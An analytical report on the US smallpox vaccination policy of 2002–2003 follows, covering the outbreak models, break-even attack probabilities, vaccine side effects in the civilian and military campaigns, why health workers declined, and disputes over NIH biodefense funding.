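If smallpox appeared, the CDC planned to use ring vaccination, also called traced vaccination. Health workers would isolate patients, then find and vaccinate their contacts. They would vaccinate more widely only if this failed. In July 2002 Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein published a model comparing that plan with mass vaccination, in which a city starts vaccinating everyone as soon as it recognises an attack.

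Their main example began with 1,000 infected people in a city of 10 million. It assumed a basic reproduction number (R0) of three, meaning that each patient would infect three others on average if nobody was immune. Science News' *Vaccine for All?* reports that ring vaccination led to 367,000 cases and 110,000 deaths in the model, while mass vaccination led to 1,830 cases and 560 deaths.

In the lecture slides *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, Kaplan (2026) explains the gap as a "race to trace". Health workers have only a few days to reach each contact before it is too late for the vaccine to work. They can't start looking until a patient falls ill, and because staff are limited, the queue gets longer as the outbreak grows. Mass vaccination doesn't have to wait for new cases, so a city could finish it in about ten days.

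The model assumed that people could infect others before health workers isolated them, and that everyone in the city was equally likely to meet everyone else. Both assumptions made it harder for tracers to reach contacts in time. Kaplan called this free mixing a worst case. With these assumptions, mass vaccination led to fewer deaths than vaccinating traced contacts whenever R0 was above 2, even if tracers identified every contact.

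Kaplan also argued that vaccinating a whole city when ring vaccination would have worked would kill a few people, while relying on ring vaccination in a large attack could lead to many thousands of deaths. So if a major attack is possible at all, he wrote, its actual likelihood "loses its importance". This is a strong argument about what to do once smallpox has appeared, but it doesn't apply to vaccination beforehand, when there would probably be no attack and people would die from the vaccine for no benefit.

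He presented the work in a three-hour talk at the White House, and in October the CDC issued detailed guidelines for mass vaccination clinics. The talk may have contributed to the guidelines, but officials published little about how they reached their decisions.

### Models that reached other conclusions

Limited measures worked better in an earlier CDC model. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Martin Meltzer and colleagues, 2001) started with 100 infected people who each infected three others. In the simulation, quarantine combined with vaccination stopped the outbreak at about 4,200 cases, and 40 million vaccine doses were enough.

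Elizabeth Halloran, Ira Longini and colleagues challenged Kaplan's result more directly in Science in November 2002. They simulated a community of 2,000 people with households, schools and day care centres, and released one to five infected terrorists into it. Ring vaccination led to only about twice as many deaths as mass vaccination, whereas in Kaplan's model the ratio was about 200. When they assumed that adults vaccinated decades earlier still had some immunity, ring vaccination did better. Halloran's group thought the results differed mainly because its simulated people had regular contacts instead of mixing freely.

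Kaplan responded by putting the group's inputs into his own model. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people when health workers vaccinate 80% of the community or 80% of contacts:

| Vaccination starts after | Mass, Halloran | Mass, Kaplan | Ring, Halloran | Ring, Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st case | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 15th case | 9.4 | 6.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| 25th case | 13.7 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

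The models mostly produce similar results when given the same inputs. Even in Halloran's model, there were 12 times as many deaths with ring vaccination as with mass vaccination if both started after the first case. The ratio fell to two only when the response was late.

Kaplan attributed the remaining difference to population size. In his model, deaths under ring vaccination rise with the number of people the outbreak can reach, while deaths under mass vaccination depend mainly on how many people the attackers infect. A community of 2,000 therefore can't produce a ratio of 200. The arithmetic is persuasive, but it assumes that people mix freely, which is much less realistic in a city of 10 million than in a small town. A smallpox patient is more likely to infect a relative or a nurse than a stranger across the city.

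Samuel Bozzette and colleagues (2003) asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether to vaccinate before an attack. They estimated how many people would die in each of several attacks if the country relied on isolation and ring vaccination:

- 7 deaths after a release from a laboratory;
- 19 if infected people spread the disease deliberately;
- 300 after an attack on a building;
- 2,735 after a low-impact airport attack;
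- 54,729 after a high-impact airport attack.

Immediate mass vaccination of the affected region added little benefit, which is the opposite of what Kaplan found. Vaccinating health care workers nationwide beforehand would cause 25 deaths, and vaccinating both these workers and the public would cause 482.

### Finding the break-even probability

These estimates allow a government to calculate the break-even probability for vaccinating in advance. Let *v* be the number of people whom advance vaccination would kill, *a* the number of deaths it would avert if an attack came, and *p* the probability of an attack while the protection lasted. Vaccination saves *p* × *a* lives on average and costs *v* lives whether or not an attack comes. It is worth doing, counting only deaths, when

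*p* × *a* > *v*, or *p* > *v* / *a*.

The break-even probability is therefore *v* / *a*. If *v* is larger than *a*, this ratio is above 100%, and vaccinating causes more deaths than it prevents even if an attack is certain.

Bozzette and colleagues calculated that vaccinating health care workers in advance would save lives on balance if the chance of the building attack exceeded 22%, or if the chance of the high-impact airport attack exceeded 0.2%. Dividing the 25 vaccine deaths by these thresholds implies that advance vaccination would avert about 114 of the 300 deaths in the building attack (25 ÷ 0.22) and 12,500 of the 54,729 in the airport attack (25 ÷ 0.002). The two smallest attacks have no such threshold, because the vaccine would kill more people than smallpox.

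Vaccinating the public as well as health care workers is much harder to justify. It would cause another 457 deaths. In the high-impact airport attack, about 42,000 people would still die if only health care workers were vaccinated. Even if vaccinating the public prevented all of those deaths, it would save lives on balance only if the chance of that attack exceeded 1.1%, more than five times the threshold for health care workers. In the building attack, fewer than 200 deaths would remain to prevent, so vaccinating the public would cause more deaths than it prevented even if the attack were certain.

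Kaplan did the same calculation for his city and showed how much the answer depends on the response to an attack. Vaccinating all 10 million residents beforehand would kill about ten people. If the city would otherwise rely on ring vaccination and lose 110,000 people, the break-even probability of an attack is 10 ÷ 110,000, or 0.009%, over the next five to ten years. It rises to 0.2% if the city would switch to mass vaccination when ring vaccination failed, and to 1.8% if it would respond with mass vaccination from the start, so a city that trusts its emergency plan has less reason to vaccinate early.

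His percentages refer to an attack on that city, so they are too low for a national decision. At the same death rate, vaccinating 280 million Americans would kill about 280. If the attack hit only one city of 10 million and the disease stayed there, each threshold would be 28 times as high, at about 0.25%, 6% and 50%.

The threshold also differs between individuals. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, compared a person's chance of catching smallpox with the chance of a serious vaccine reaction. Even with a one in ten chance of an attack that began with 1,000 cases, an average member of the public faced more danger from the vaccine than from smallpox. A health care worker should accept vaccination if the chance of such an attack was above one in 1,000 and the chance of meeting an infectious patient was above one in 100. For an investigator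 with a 40% chance of meeting a patient, an attack risk of one in 16,000 was enough to justify vaccination. These figures support ACIP's original idea of vaccinating small teams with a high chance of contact with patients.

The government's *vaccination program statement* (2002) gave a separate justification for vaccinating troops abroad: it might not be feasible to vaccinate them during an emergency. When a response after exposure is unreliable, vaccinating in advance averts more deaths, which lowers the break-even probability.

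Kaplan noted that preparing might make an attack less likely, which the formula does not account for. If so, vaccination would do more good than the formula implies, though an enemy could also respond by choosing a different microbe.

### The assumptions that mattered most

Bozzette's group took its estimates of transmission from historical outbreaks. It assumed that once ring vaccination began, each patient would infect only 0.1 other people on average, however large the attack and however few vaccinators were available. Kaplan showed that the group's death estimates roughly follow a simple formula:

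deaths = people first infected × share of the population not vaccinated beforehand × (1 + R before control) ÷ (1 − R after control) × chance of dying.

If nobody has been vaccinated, each patient infects three others before control and 0.1 after it, and 30% of patients die, the formula gives about 1.3 deaths for each person the attackers infect, compared with 110 in Kaplan's main example. If control were weaker, raising the 0.1 to 0.8 would give 4.5 times as many deaths. Kaplan wrote, "It is dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works." The 0.1 assumption also explains why mass vaccination seemed to add so little, because even a perfect response could then reduce deaths by only 10%.

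Defenders of ring vaccination argued that it had helped to eradicate smallpox. Kaplan replied that the campaigns had vaccinated far more widely than the term suggests: 512 people per case in Somalia, 656 in India during 1974 and 5,700 in Brazil. In India, workers vaccinated entire villages, starting with patients' households. This weakens the claim that a few vaccinations around each case would be enough, but it doesn't show that a whole city must be vaccinated, since even 5,700 people is a small share of a city of 10 million.

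Later studies continued to examine transmission, speed and the size of the attack. Hall, Egan and colleagues (2007) found in *Comparison of smallpox outbreak control strategies using a spatial metapopulation model* that isolation and contact tracing could minimise deaths in Great Britain, but only under optimistic assumptions, such as an R0 of 3 and about ten initial cases. R0 was uncertain in a population with little immunity. In an appendix to another modelling paper, Elderd and colleagues tested starting assumptions for R0 with medians of 1.8, 7 and 15.4.

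Delay had a large effect even in Meltzer's 2001 model. If each patient infected five people and large-scale measures began 45 days after the release, an outbreak required 43 million doses on average, but a stockpile sufficient for 95% of the simulated outbreaks required 140 million. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols*, a more recent South Korean modelling study, found mass vaccination essential when doctors recognised the outbreak late.

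### The probability of an attack and the war in Iraq

The models took the probability of an attack as given, and officials never published an estimate. Modlin said the government had told ACIP that the risk was "low but not zero" and that the committee could not put a number on it. That description fits a chance of one in 10,000 as well as one in 50. Using Bozzette's figures for the high-impact airport attack, one in 10,000 would be too low to justify vaccinating health care workers, while one in 50 would be ten times the probability needed.

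Bush disclosed little more, saying in the White House's *President Delivers Remarks on Smallpox* (2002) that hostile regimes "may possess this dangerous virus" but that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Some supporters of wider vaccination put more weight on the consequences of an attack than on its likelihood. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* accepted that the likelihood was debatable but stressed that about 42% of Americans were under 30 and probably had never had the vaccine. That is a reason to expect a high death toll, which lowers the break-even probability, but it does not show whether the real probability of an attack was above it.

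The National Academies committee that reviewed the programme concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* that the government never fully explained why it wanted to vaccinate 500,000 volunteers, then 10 million, and then the public. Some of the intelligence may have been classified, which would have limited what officials could say. But they could have published the attack scenarios they were considering and a range of probabilities without revealing their sources.

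The approaching war with Iraq was probably an important part of the missing explanation. News reports in 2002 quoted unnamed officials who said the government had information about Iraqi stocks of smallpox. In October Julie Gerberding, the CDC director, explained why the administration wanted to vaccinate more people than ACIP had proposed in June. She said there was still no imminent threat, but "we are in the process of considering war on our enemies" and the context had "changed a bit". A war could reasonably raise the estimated risk of an attack, since a government facing overthrow has less to lose by using a forbidden weapon.

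A presentation by Connecticut's health commissioner, which Kaplan includes in his slides, said that the threat of war had put smallpox planning on a fast track. The planners hoped to be ready by February 2003 if there was a war, and the United States invaded Iraq that March.

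## Who was vaccinated, who was harmed and why most declined

Four doctors in Connecticut received the campaign's first civilian smallpox vaccinations on 24 January 2003. The federal government hoped that about 500,000 health workers would volunteer within 30 days, and states planned for nearly 440,000. According to CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination*, 39,213 had been vaccinated by the end of the year, about 8% of the federal target. The armed forces, which could order people to take the same vaccine, gave it to 450,293 in about five and a half months.

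The military campaign vaccinated enough people to establish a heart risk that planners had not expected. The civilian campaign is more useful for understanding why so few people volunteered, since most health workers had said in surveys that they were willing to be vaccinated.

### How the civilian campaign stalled

The CDC ran the campaign through 62 states, cities and territories, most of which were not ready when it began. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (April 2003) reported that more than half had not requested any vaccine by the first day. The running totals below come from GAO, the CDC and the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review the CDC commissioned from the health branch of the National Academies.

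| Date | Civilian total |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2003 | 4 |
| 21 February 2003 | 7,354 |
| 21 March 2003 | 25,645 |
| 4 April 2003 | 31,297 |
| 25 July 2003 | 38,004 |
| 31 December 2003 | 39,213 |
| 31 July 2004 | 39,579 |

After a slow first fortnight, between 3,000 and 5,000 people a week volunteered for the vaccine. In late March two volunteers died of heart attacks, and the weekly number fell below 1,500, then to a few hundred by the end of April. In August 2004 five people nationwide received the vaccine.

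The heart attacks explain the collapse in April but not most of the shortfall. By 21 March, before news of the deaths, the campaign had reached only 5% of its target, and the 30-day deadline had passed a month earlier. Even at 5,000 people a week, it would have needed nearly two years to vaccinate 500,000.

The volunteers were also unevenly spread. Eight states accounted for about half of them in early April. In June the CDC reported that 40% of acute-care hospitals had at least one vaccinated employee, but only one in ten had two or more. Most hospitals therefore had at most one person who could safely look after the first smallpox patient.

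When GAO asked about the low numbers, CDC officials said that as few as 50,000 vaccinated workers could mount an effective response. They gave no evidence for the new figure and did not ask states to revise their plans. The campaign came fairly close to 50,000, but if that was enough, it is hard to see why the government had asked for ten times as many.

### What the safety surveillance could detect

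Anyone could report an illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national register run by the CDC and FDA. The register therefore included illnesses that followed the vaccine by coincidence. For this campaign the CDC also followed up volunteers to find any illness that needed medical care. It labelled a case confirmed if laboratory or other diagnostic tests verified it, probable if investigators had ruled out other causes, and suspected if the symptoms fitted but the evidence was incomplete.

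The CDC's separate data system for the campaign was not working until three weeks after vaccinations began. Some health departments then had trouble using it because they lacked a reliable internet connection.

The bigger limitation was the small number of volunteers. At the 1960s rate of 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions per million first-time recipients, about 0.5 to 2 such reactions would be expected among 38,000 people. Most of the volunteers had also had the vaccine as children, which probably lowered their risk. A campaign of this size could therefore easily have no such reactions even if its screening did not work.

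A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 38,000 people that is about 79 per million, which is above the entire historical range. Surveillance of the civilian campaign could detect a fairly common problem or an unusual cluster, but it could not show that the vaccine had become safer.

### Illness among the volunteers

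*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* (Casey, Iskander and colleagues, 2005) covers 37,901 people who received the vaccine by the end of October 2003. The CDC's running totals of vaccinations are slightly higher, perhaps because they include repeat doses. Of the 822 adverse event reports, 722 described minor problems such as fever, rash and headache.

The other 100 reports were serious. Eighty-five people went to hospital, ten had life-threatening illnesses, two suffered permanent disabilities and three died. That is one serious report for every 379 volunteers. Although the vaccine was given to healthy people, more than three-quarters of them were between 40 and 64, and in any group of that age some people will fall seriously ill over a few months, even without a vaccine.

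The heart cases stood out because nobody had predicted them. Twenty-one people had myopericarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it. Ten had ischaemic events, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle. CIDRAP News' *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* (2005) breaks these ten down into six heart attacks, two of them fatal, and four cases of angina, or chest pain. Casey and colleagues wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether the vaccine caused any of the ten. The rate of ischaemic events did not seem to be higher than among comparable unvaccinated people.

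The evidence on myopericarditis was stronger, mostly because of military doctors' findings. Among civilians, the Institute of Medicine lists five probable cases, 16 suspected and none confirmed. One of the first two patients had had a flu-like illness with chest pain before her vaccination, so the CDC suspected a different infection.

The complications doctors feared most were rare or absent. There was one case of brain inflammation and two of generalised vaccinia, in which the vaccine virus causes a rash over the body. Nobody developed progressive vaccinia, a spreading infection that can kill people with weak immune systems, or eczema vaccinatum, a severe reaction in people with certain skin diseases. No volunteer passed the virus to anyone else. Casey and colleagues partly attributed these results to careful screening and to the volunteers' age, since people vaccinated in childhood tend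 to react less when vaccinated again.

### The heart deaths of March 2003

By 21 March seven civilians had reported heart problems, according to CDC's *Cardiac Adverse Events Following Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). Three had heart attacks, two had angina and two had myopericarditis. Two of the seven died, women aged 50 and 57 who both had high blood pressure and a history of smoking. A man in the military programme also died of a heart attack after vaccination.

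The CDC used national death rates for people of the volunteers' ages to judge whether the deaths were coincidences. It expected one or two volunteers aged 45 to 64 to die of heart disease within three weeks of vaccination even if the vaccine was harmless, so two heart deaths did not seem unusual.

That comparison may be too reassuring, because national death rates include people who are too ill to work. By the same method, the CDC expected four to six deaths from all causes in that age group. Yet Casey and colleagues found only three deaths in the entire campaign, which vaccinated about 50% more people. Either the volunteers were healthier than average or some deaths went unreported. If the volunteers were healthier, the CDC should have expected fewer heart deaths too. A later study of death certificates gives better grounds for thinking the vaccine was not to blame, as it found no rise in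 heart deaths after New York City's mass vaccination in 1947.

Without waiting for that research, the CDC advised clinics on 26 March to defer people with heart disease, and ACIP held an emergency meeting two days later. The panel recommended excluding anyone with known heart disease or at least three major risk factors, such as smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. A working group also wanted to exclude everyone over 50, but the panel refused because older people had usually been vaccinated before and seemed less likely to suffer the vaccine's other complications.

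The CDC accepted the advice and rewrote its screening and consent forms. Several states stopped vaccinating while they waited for guidance, and some never properly restarted.

All ten ischaemic events occurred before the alert. Roughly 70% to 75% of the volunteers had received the vaccine by then, so if the ten cases had fallen at random, the chance of all of them coming before the alert was only about 3% to 6%. The new screening therefore probably kept out people who would have had heart attacks. It would have done so even if the vaccine were harmless, because people with heart disease are more likely to have a heart attack in any given month.

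### What the military programme found

GAO's second report, *Smallpox Vaccination* (December 2003), reviewed the military programme. The Pentagon began with a pilot at four medical centres, then vaccinated its medical teams and the troops it expected to deploy. With war in Iraq approaching, it vaccinated up to 64,000 people in a single week.

Vaccination was compulsory for these groups unless a person had a medical exemption. Exemption rates ranged from 11% to 34% across units, and most exemptions were for skin conditions. A soldier could also be exempt if someone in the household was pregnant or had eczema, so rates were lower among deployed troops living away from home.

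Halsell, Riddle and colleagues published the first analysis of heart inflammation, *Myopericarditis Following Smallpox Vaccination among Vaccinia-Naive US Military Personnel*. They found 18 probable cases among 230,734 first-time recipients, or 7.8 per 100,000, which was 3.6 times the rate among unvaccinated personnel. All 18 were white men aged 21 to 33. Within the month after vaccination, the onset of their symptoms clustered between days seven and 19. The analysis found no cases among 95,622 people who had received the vaccine before.

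A later count found more than twice the earlier rate. Arness, Eckart and colleagues (2004), in *Myopericarditis following smallpox vaccination*, followed 347,516 first-time recipients and found 16.11 cases of myopericarditis per 100,000 within 30 days, against an expected 2.16. That is about 56 cases, of which about seven or eight would have occurred anyway, so the vaccine probably caused around 48, or about 140 per million first-time recipients. Among 145,155 people who had been vaccinated before, the rate was 2.07 per 100,000, almost exactly the expected rate.

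Part of the increase between the two counts may have come from doctors looking harder. By the summer of 2003 military doctors knew about the risk, and they may have tested recently vaccinated soldiers with chest pain more thoroughly than unvaccinated ones, which could exaggerate the difference between the groups. More thorough testing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because doctors presumably looked just as hard at soldiers being vaccinated for a second time and found nothing unusual.

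The condition was usually mild. None of the first ten military patients was severely ill, and all of them returned to duty.

Compulsory vaccination made the military evidence much better than the civilian data. The Pentagon knew how many people had received the vaccine and when, and it could compare their medical records with those of unvaccinated colleagues. A few dozen extra cases of heart trouble were noticeable because the recipients were mostly young and had passed a health screening, so few would normally have had it. Chest pain in civilians in their fifties was harder to link to the vaccine because it has many other causes at that age.

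The number of first-time recipients mattered even more. Fewer than about 9,500 civilian volunteers were receiving the vaccine for the first time. At the military rate, the vaccine would have caused one or two cases of myopericarditis among them, too few to distinguish from chance. The 21 civilian cases amount to 55 per 100,000, more than three times the military rate, but most were only suspected. Counting only confirmed and probable cases, as Arness and colleagues did, gives a civilian rate of about 13 per 100,000.

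In earlier campaigns, doctors in Finland had reported myopericarditis in vaccinated conscripts, and there were other cases in Europe and Australia, but most of those countries used a more virulent strain of the vaccine virus. American records from the 1960s mainly concerned children, in whom doctors could have missed the condition, and the tests of the time were less sensitive. Mary Wright and Anthony Fauci of NIAID thought it unclear whether the risk had grown or doctors had become better at detecting the condition, according to CIDRAP News' *Smallpox shot program called safe despite heart complications* (2003).

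The military data had weaknesses too. Soldiers often received several vaccines at once, which made it hard to tell which one had caused a reaction. Two expert panels examined four deaths and concluded that vaccination might have triggered one of them, the death of a 22-year-old reservist who had received smallpox and other vaccines. Some experts warned that results from young, carefully screened people might not apply to the whole population.

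### Predicted and observed harm

GAO's two reports let us compare the rates of the 1960s with those among 501,946 vaccinated service members. The heart figure comes from Arness and colleagues. All rates are per million people.

| Harm | Earlier rate | Military rate, 2002–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Virus spreads to another part of the body | 25 to 532 | 124 |
| Virus spreads to another person | 20 to 60 | 56 |
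| Life-threatening reactions | 14 to 52 | about 4 |
| Deaths | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Myopericarditis | not established | 161 |

The earlier figures for deaths and life-threatening reactions cover only first-time recipients, as does the military figure for myopericarditis. The military figure for life-threatening reactions is based on one case of brain inflammation and one severe skin reaction. Deaths are given as a range because it is uncertain whether the vaccine killed the reservist.

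Predictions that life-threatening reactions would be more common than in the 1960s were wrong for this group. Screening kept out most people with weakened immune systems, and ten men who learned only after vaccination that they had HIV suffered no complications. The low number of severe reactions could be partly luck if the 1960s rate was near 14 per million, but luck is an unlikely explanation if it was near 52.

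Screening did less to stop the virus spreading to others. The military rate of spread was near the top of the old range, possibly because soldiers live at close quarters and share laundry. The virus reached partners and other close contacts, and one baby caught it through breastfeeding after the father had infected the mother. However, no military health worker infected a patient, which was the kind of spread civilian hospitals feared most.

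The prediction therefore overestimated the known dangers and omitted the most common serious one. If half of the ten million workers in the planned second stage had been first-time recipients, there would have been about 700 extra cases of myopericarditis at the military rate. The number might have been lower, because nearly all the military patients were men and many health workers are women. Few if any of the workers affected would have died, so including these cases would have made little difference to the pre-campaign models, which counted deaths. But the illness would have put several hundred people out of work for a time and left them with medical bills.

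### Who would pay for injuries

At first, the federal government offered no compensation to volunteers injured by the vaccine. Officials expected health insurance and workers' compensation to cover the cost, but coverage varied between states and did not always include people who had volunteered to be vaccinated.

The people giving the vaccine had better protection. The Homeland Security Act shielded manufacturers, vaccinators and hospitals that ran clinics from lawsuits, and the campaign began on the day this protection took effect. But a hospital might still be liable if one of its nurses received the vaccine at a health department and then infected a patient.

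Unions and professional bodies objected. The Service Employees International Union, which represents many hospital workers, and the union for state and local government employees both called for a full compensation scheme. The service employees' union also wanted vaccinators to use a safer needle. The American Nurses Association and the American Hospital Association asked for a no-fault compensation scheme that would also cover people who caught the virus from a volunteer. These groups generally supported preparing for an attack, so their objections were mostly about terms the government could change.

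The government changed the compensation arrangements slowly. The administration proposed a scheme in March, six weeks after vaccinations began. One early version covered only people who received the vaccine within 180 days, which critics thought would pressure workers to get vaccinated quickly. Bush signed the compensation law on 30 April. The government published its table of covered injuries in August and the rules for running the scheme in December.

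Recruitment did not recover after the law passed, but that is weak evidence that compensation did not matter. By then the heart cases had frightened people and the invasion of Iraq was largely over. A scheme in place in January might have had more effect on recruitment. It would also have been fairer, because the government was asking people to take a medical risk mainly for the benefit of others.

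### Why hospitals and health workers declined

Surveys in late 2002 had suggested that recruitment would be easy. *Attitudes of healthcare workers in U.S. hospitals regarding smallpox vaccination* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2003) reported that 61% of emergency and intensive care staff surveyed at 21 hospitals in ten states were willing to have the vaccine. The figure was 73% in a similar survey. In a third, at five children's emergency departments, it was 72%, according to a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hospital infection specialists were less keen. Infection Control Today's *Survey of Epidemiologists Reveals Support for Smallpox Vaccination* reported that 56% supported vaccinating volunteer teams and 27% opposed it, though only a fifth of those invited replied.

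Agreeing to a vaccine in a survey is easy, but by February 2003 workers had to decide whether to risk sick leave, lost pay and infecting their families. HealthDay's *Health workers balk at smallpox vaccinations* (2003) found that some also had political objections related to the war on terrorism. Two weeks into the campaign, the CDC had shipped 204,600 doses and counted 687 volunteers.

Many workers never had to decide whether to be vaccinated, because their hospitals declined to take part. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, estimated that about a third of hospitals would stay out. Sibbald reported in the Canadian Medical Association Journal that Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta refused to vaccinate front-line staff until there was a clear and "imminent danger" of smallpox. These refusals help reconcile the survey results with the low turnout, since a willing nurse at a hospital like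 Grady might have had nowhere convenient to get vaccinated.

Hospitals feared that staff would pass the live vaccine virus to patients with cancer, transplants or HIV. They also worried about lawsuits and about losing nurses to sick leave when wards were already short of staff. The fear of infecting patients was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. At the historical rate, 39,213 volunteers would have infected about one to two other people, and hospitals treat the people such an infection could kill. No civilian volunteer infected anyone, which is reassuring but could easily have happened by chance.

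Some hospitals planned to vaccinate later. One university health system set out three conditions, any of which would make it start, as the National Academies recounted:

- a case of smallpox anywhere in the world;
- information from the federal or state government about a serious risk;
- the discovery of smallpox virus outside the two official laboratories.

Paul Offit, ACIP's only dissenter, worked at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which also declined. He argued in *Will 'dropout fever' spread* that there would be time to respond after an attack. Some newspapers scorned such decisions in editorials that called workers who refused "refuseniks" and "vaccine-dodgers", and some doctors said people had called them unpatriotic.

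### Poor communication or sound judgement?

The Institute of Medicine's committee put most of the blame on the government's failure to explain itself. Officials never explained the size of the campaign, why they had chosen smallpox as the main threat, or why the matter was urgent if no attack was imminent. The president of one large hospital system told the committee that he lacked the evidence to justify vaccinating even a core team of 100. He had wondered whether the government knew of something worse, such as a weaponised virus, and was keeping it secret.

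Good evidence supports this explanation. Most health workers had said they were willing to be vaccinated, and months after the campaign began, state health officials were still asking for the reasoning behind it. According to *Bioterrorism program may harm public trust*, Pamela Sankar and other ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania feared that continuing without understanding why people refused could damage trust in other vaccination campaigns.

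The Institute of Medicine committee's remit also made this conclusion more likely. The CDC had asked for advice on carrying out the programme, and the committee chose not to comment on whether the policy itself was right. A committee that doesn't judge the policy is likely to look for faults in how officials presented it.

A fuller explanation would have been more honest, but it might well have reduced turnout, because it would have had to disclose how uncertain the intelligence was. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the prewar evidence that Iraq had smallpox was weak. American inspectors had found no smallpox there by September 2003, and in their final report they said they had found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the virus. These findings came too late to cause the fall in recruitment, but they suggest that any volunteers who doubted the evidence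 were right.

The other explanation is that health workers and hospitals understood the choice well enough. They knew that the vaccine carried some risk, that officials considered an attack unlikely, and that vaccination could still work if given within a few days of exposure. Even Schable, a CDC official who responded to the review in Relias Media's *IOM*, said, "You do have several days to respond to an attack."

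Waiting was risky too. Staff who treated the first patient might be exposed before anyone recognised the disease, and the country was not yet ready to vaccinate everyone quickly. In July 2003 Julie Gerberding, the CDC director, acknowledged that clinics could not be opened everywhere the next day and the nation immunised in ten days. The vaccine was also much safer for screened adults than the publicity implied. If all 500,000 workers had accepted, the vaccine would probably have killed one person at most. People who expected to investigate or treat the first cases had good reason to volunteer, which was consistent with Meltzer's figures.

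For most of the others, declining was a sound judgement given what anyone outside the government knew in early 2003. They would probably never meet a smallpox patient in the first days of an outbreak, and they could get the vaccine after the first case. The CDC's own figure of 50,000 implies that the remaining 450,000 volunteers would have added little.

Clearer communication would have helped most in recruiting the small teams. The government could have asked for perhaps 50,000 volunteers, explained what each team would do and offered compensation from the first day. With a smaller target, it could also have made sure that every region had a team, instead of counting volunteers wherever they came forward.

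The government could also have set a date to reconsider the smallpox programme. In 1977, after a vaccination campaign against a swine influenza epidemic that never came, GAO had recommended formal review points for programmes based on very limited evidence, but the smallpox programme had none. In May 2003 the Institute of Medicine's committee called for a pause before the second stage, and in June ACIP advised against expanding beyond the response teams. Gerberding said the CDC would carry on, and officials never publicly revised their assessment of the threat, even after inspectors found no smallpox in Iraq. In July 2004 D. A. Henderson, an adviser to the health department, said that vaccinating first responders was no longer necessary because the country now had enough vaccine for everyone.

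## Effects on scientists and health departments

The smallpox campaign took nurses and health officials away from other work. Critics thought biodefense had also taken money and people from research on common bacteria.

### The microbiologists' letter

In early 2005, 758 microbiologists signed a letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH. *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues) called NIH's emphasis on biodefense "a misdirection of NIH priorities". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. Stanley Falkow, who had already complained about the lack of coordination in bioterrorism research, also signed. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), all the signers had either served on the NIH panels that reviewed bacteriology grants or received grants through them, so they knew the field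 well but also had a stake in how NIH funded it.

The letter counted NIAID's grants before and after the start of FY2001:

| Subject of the grant | FY1996–2000 | FY2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Model microbes, which scientists study to learn how cells work | 490 | 289 | down 41% |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | down 27% |

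The later period is eight months shorter, which exaggerates the declines. The falls in grants per year are still large, at about 32% for model microbes and about 16% for other disease-causing microbes.

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) replied that biodefense had not taken money from anything else. The administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense research, and if NIH had not received it, the Pentagon or Homeland Security would have. NIH's budget for FY2003 would then have been $1.5 billion smaller. NIAID published its own figures:

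| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget ($ million) | Other budget ($ million) | Biodefense grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (planned) | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

### Was the money new?

The budget figures support NIAID's position that it did not take money from its other programmes to pay for anthrax research. If it had, those programmes should have grown more slowly than the rest of NIH. Instead, NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew by 52% from FY2000 to FY2005, while NIH's total non-biodefense budget grew by 50%.

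The number of NIAID's other grants fell by 6% between FY2003 and FY2005, even though the money for them rose. NIAID blamed inflation, but the average cost of these grants rose by about 16% in those two years, while consumer prices rose by about 6%. The table appears to count every grant running in a given year, including those awarded earlier. Since most grants last several years, new awards could have fallen by more than 6%.

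NIAID's "other" category is also broad. It includes AIDS, malaria and immunology, so basic bacteriology could have shrunk while the category as a whole grew. The letter's count was too narrow, because it included only grants reviewed by four panels. NIAID said that 21 panels reviewed its grants on bacterial physiology in FY2000 and 30 in FY2004, so some of the work missing from the letter's count may have gone to other panels. NIAID showed that total awards in bacterial physiology rose sharply after FY2002 but did not say how many of the additional awards were for biodefense.

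The two sides also disagreed about what counted as biodefense. NIAID's biodefense money supported research on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and salmonella. The letter named tuberculosis and salmonella infections as important to public health. Between FY2000 and FY2004, NIAID's spending on outside research rose by 105% for tuberculosis and 270% for salmonella. Not all of that money came from biodefense funds, but the biodefense programme seems to have been useful against more than anthrax and smallpox.

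A before-and-after comparison can show that the mix of grants changed, but not what would have happened without the biodefense money. NIH's budget grew quickly until FY2003, then more slowly. Growth outside biodefense fell from 15% in FY2001 to 2% in FY2005, which would have made grants harder to get even without the anthrax attacks. A fairer test would compare the bacteriology grants with those in a field that biodefense had barely affected. Another 77 scientists, who worked in NIH's own laboratories, soon joined the protest and, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, also criticised the agency's funding priorities.

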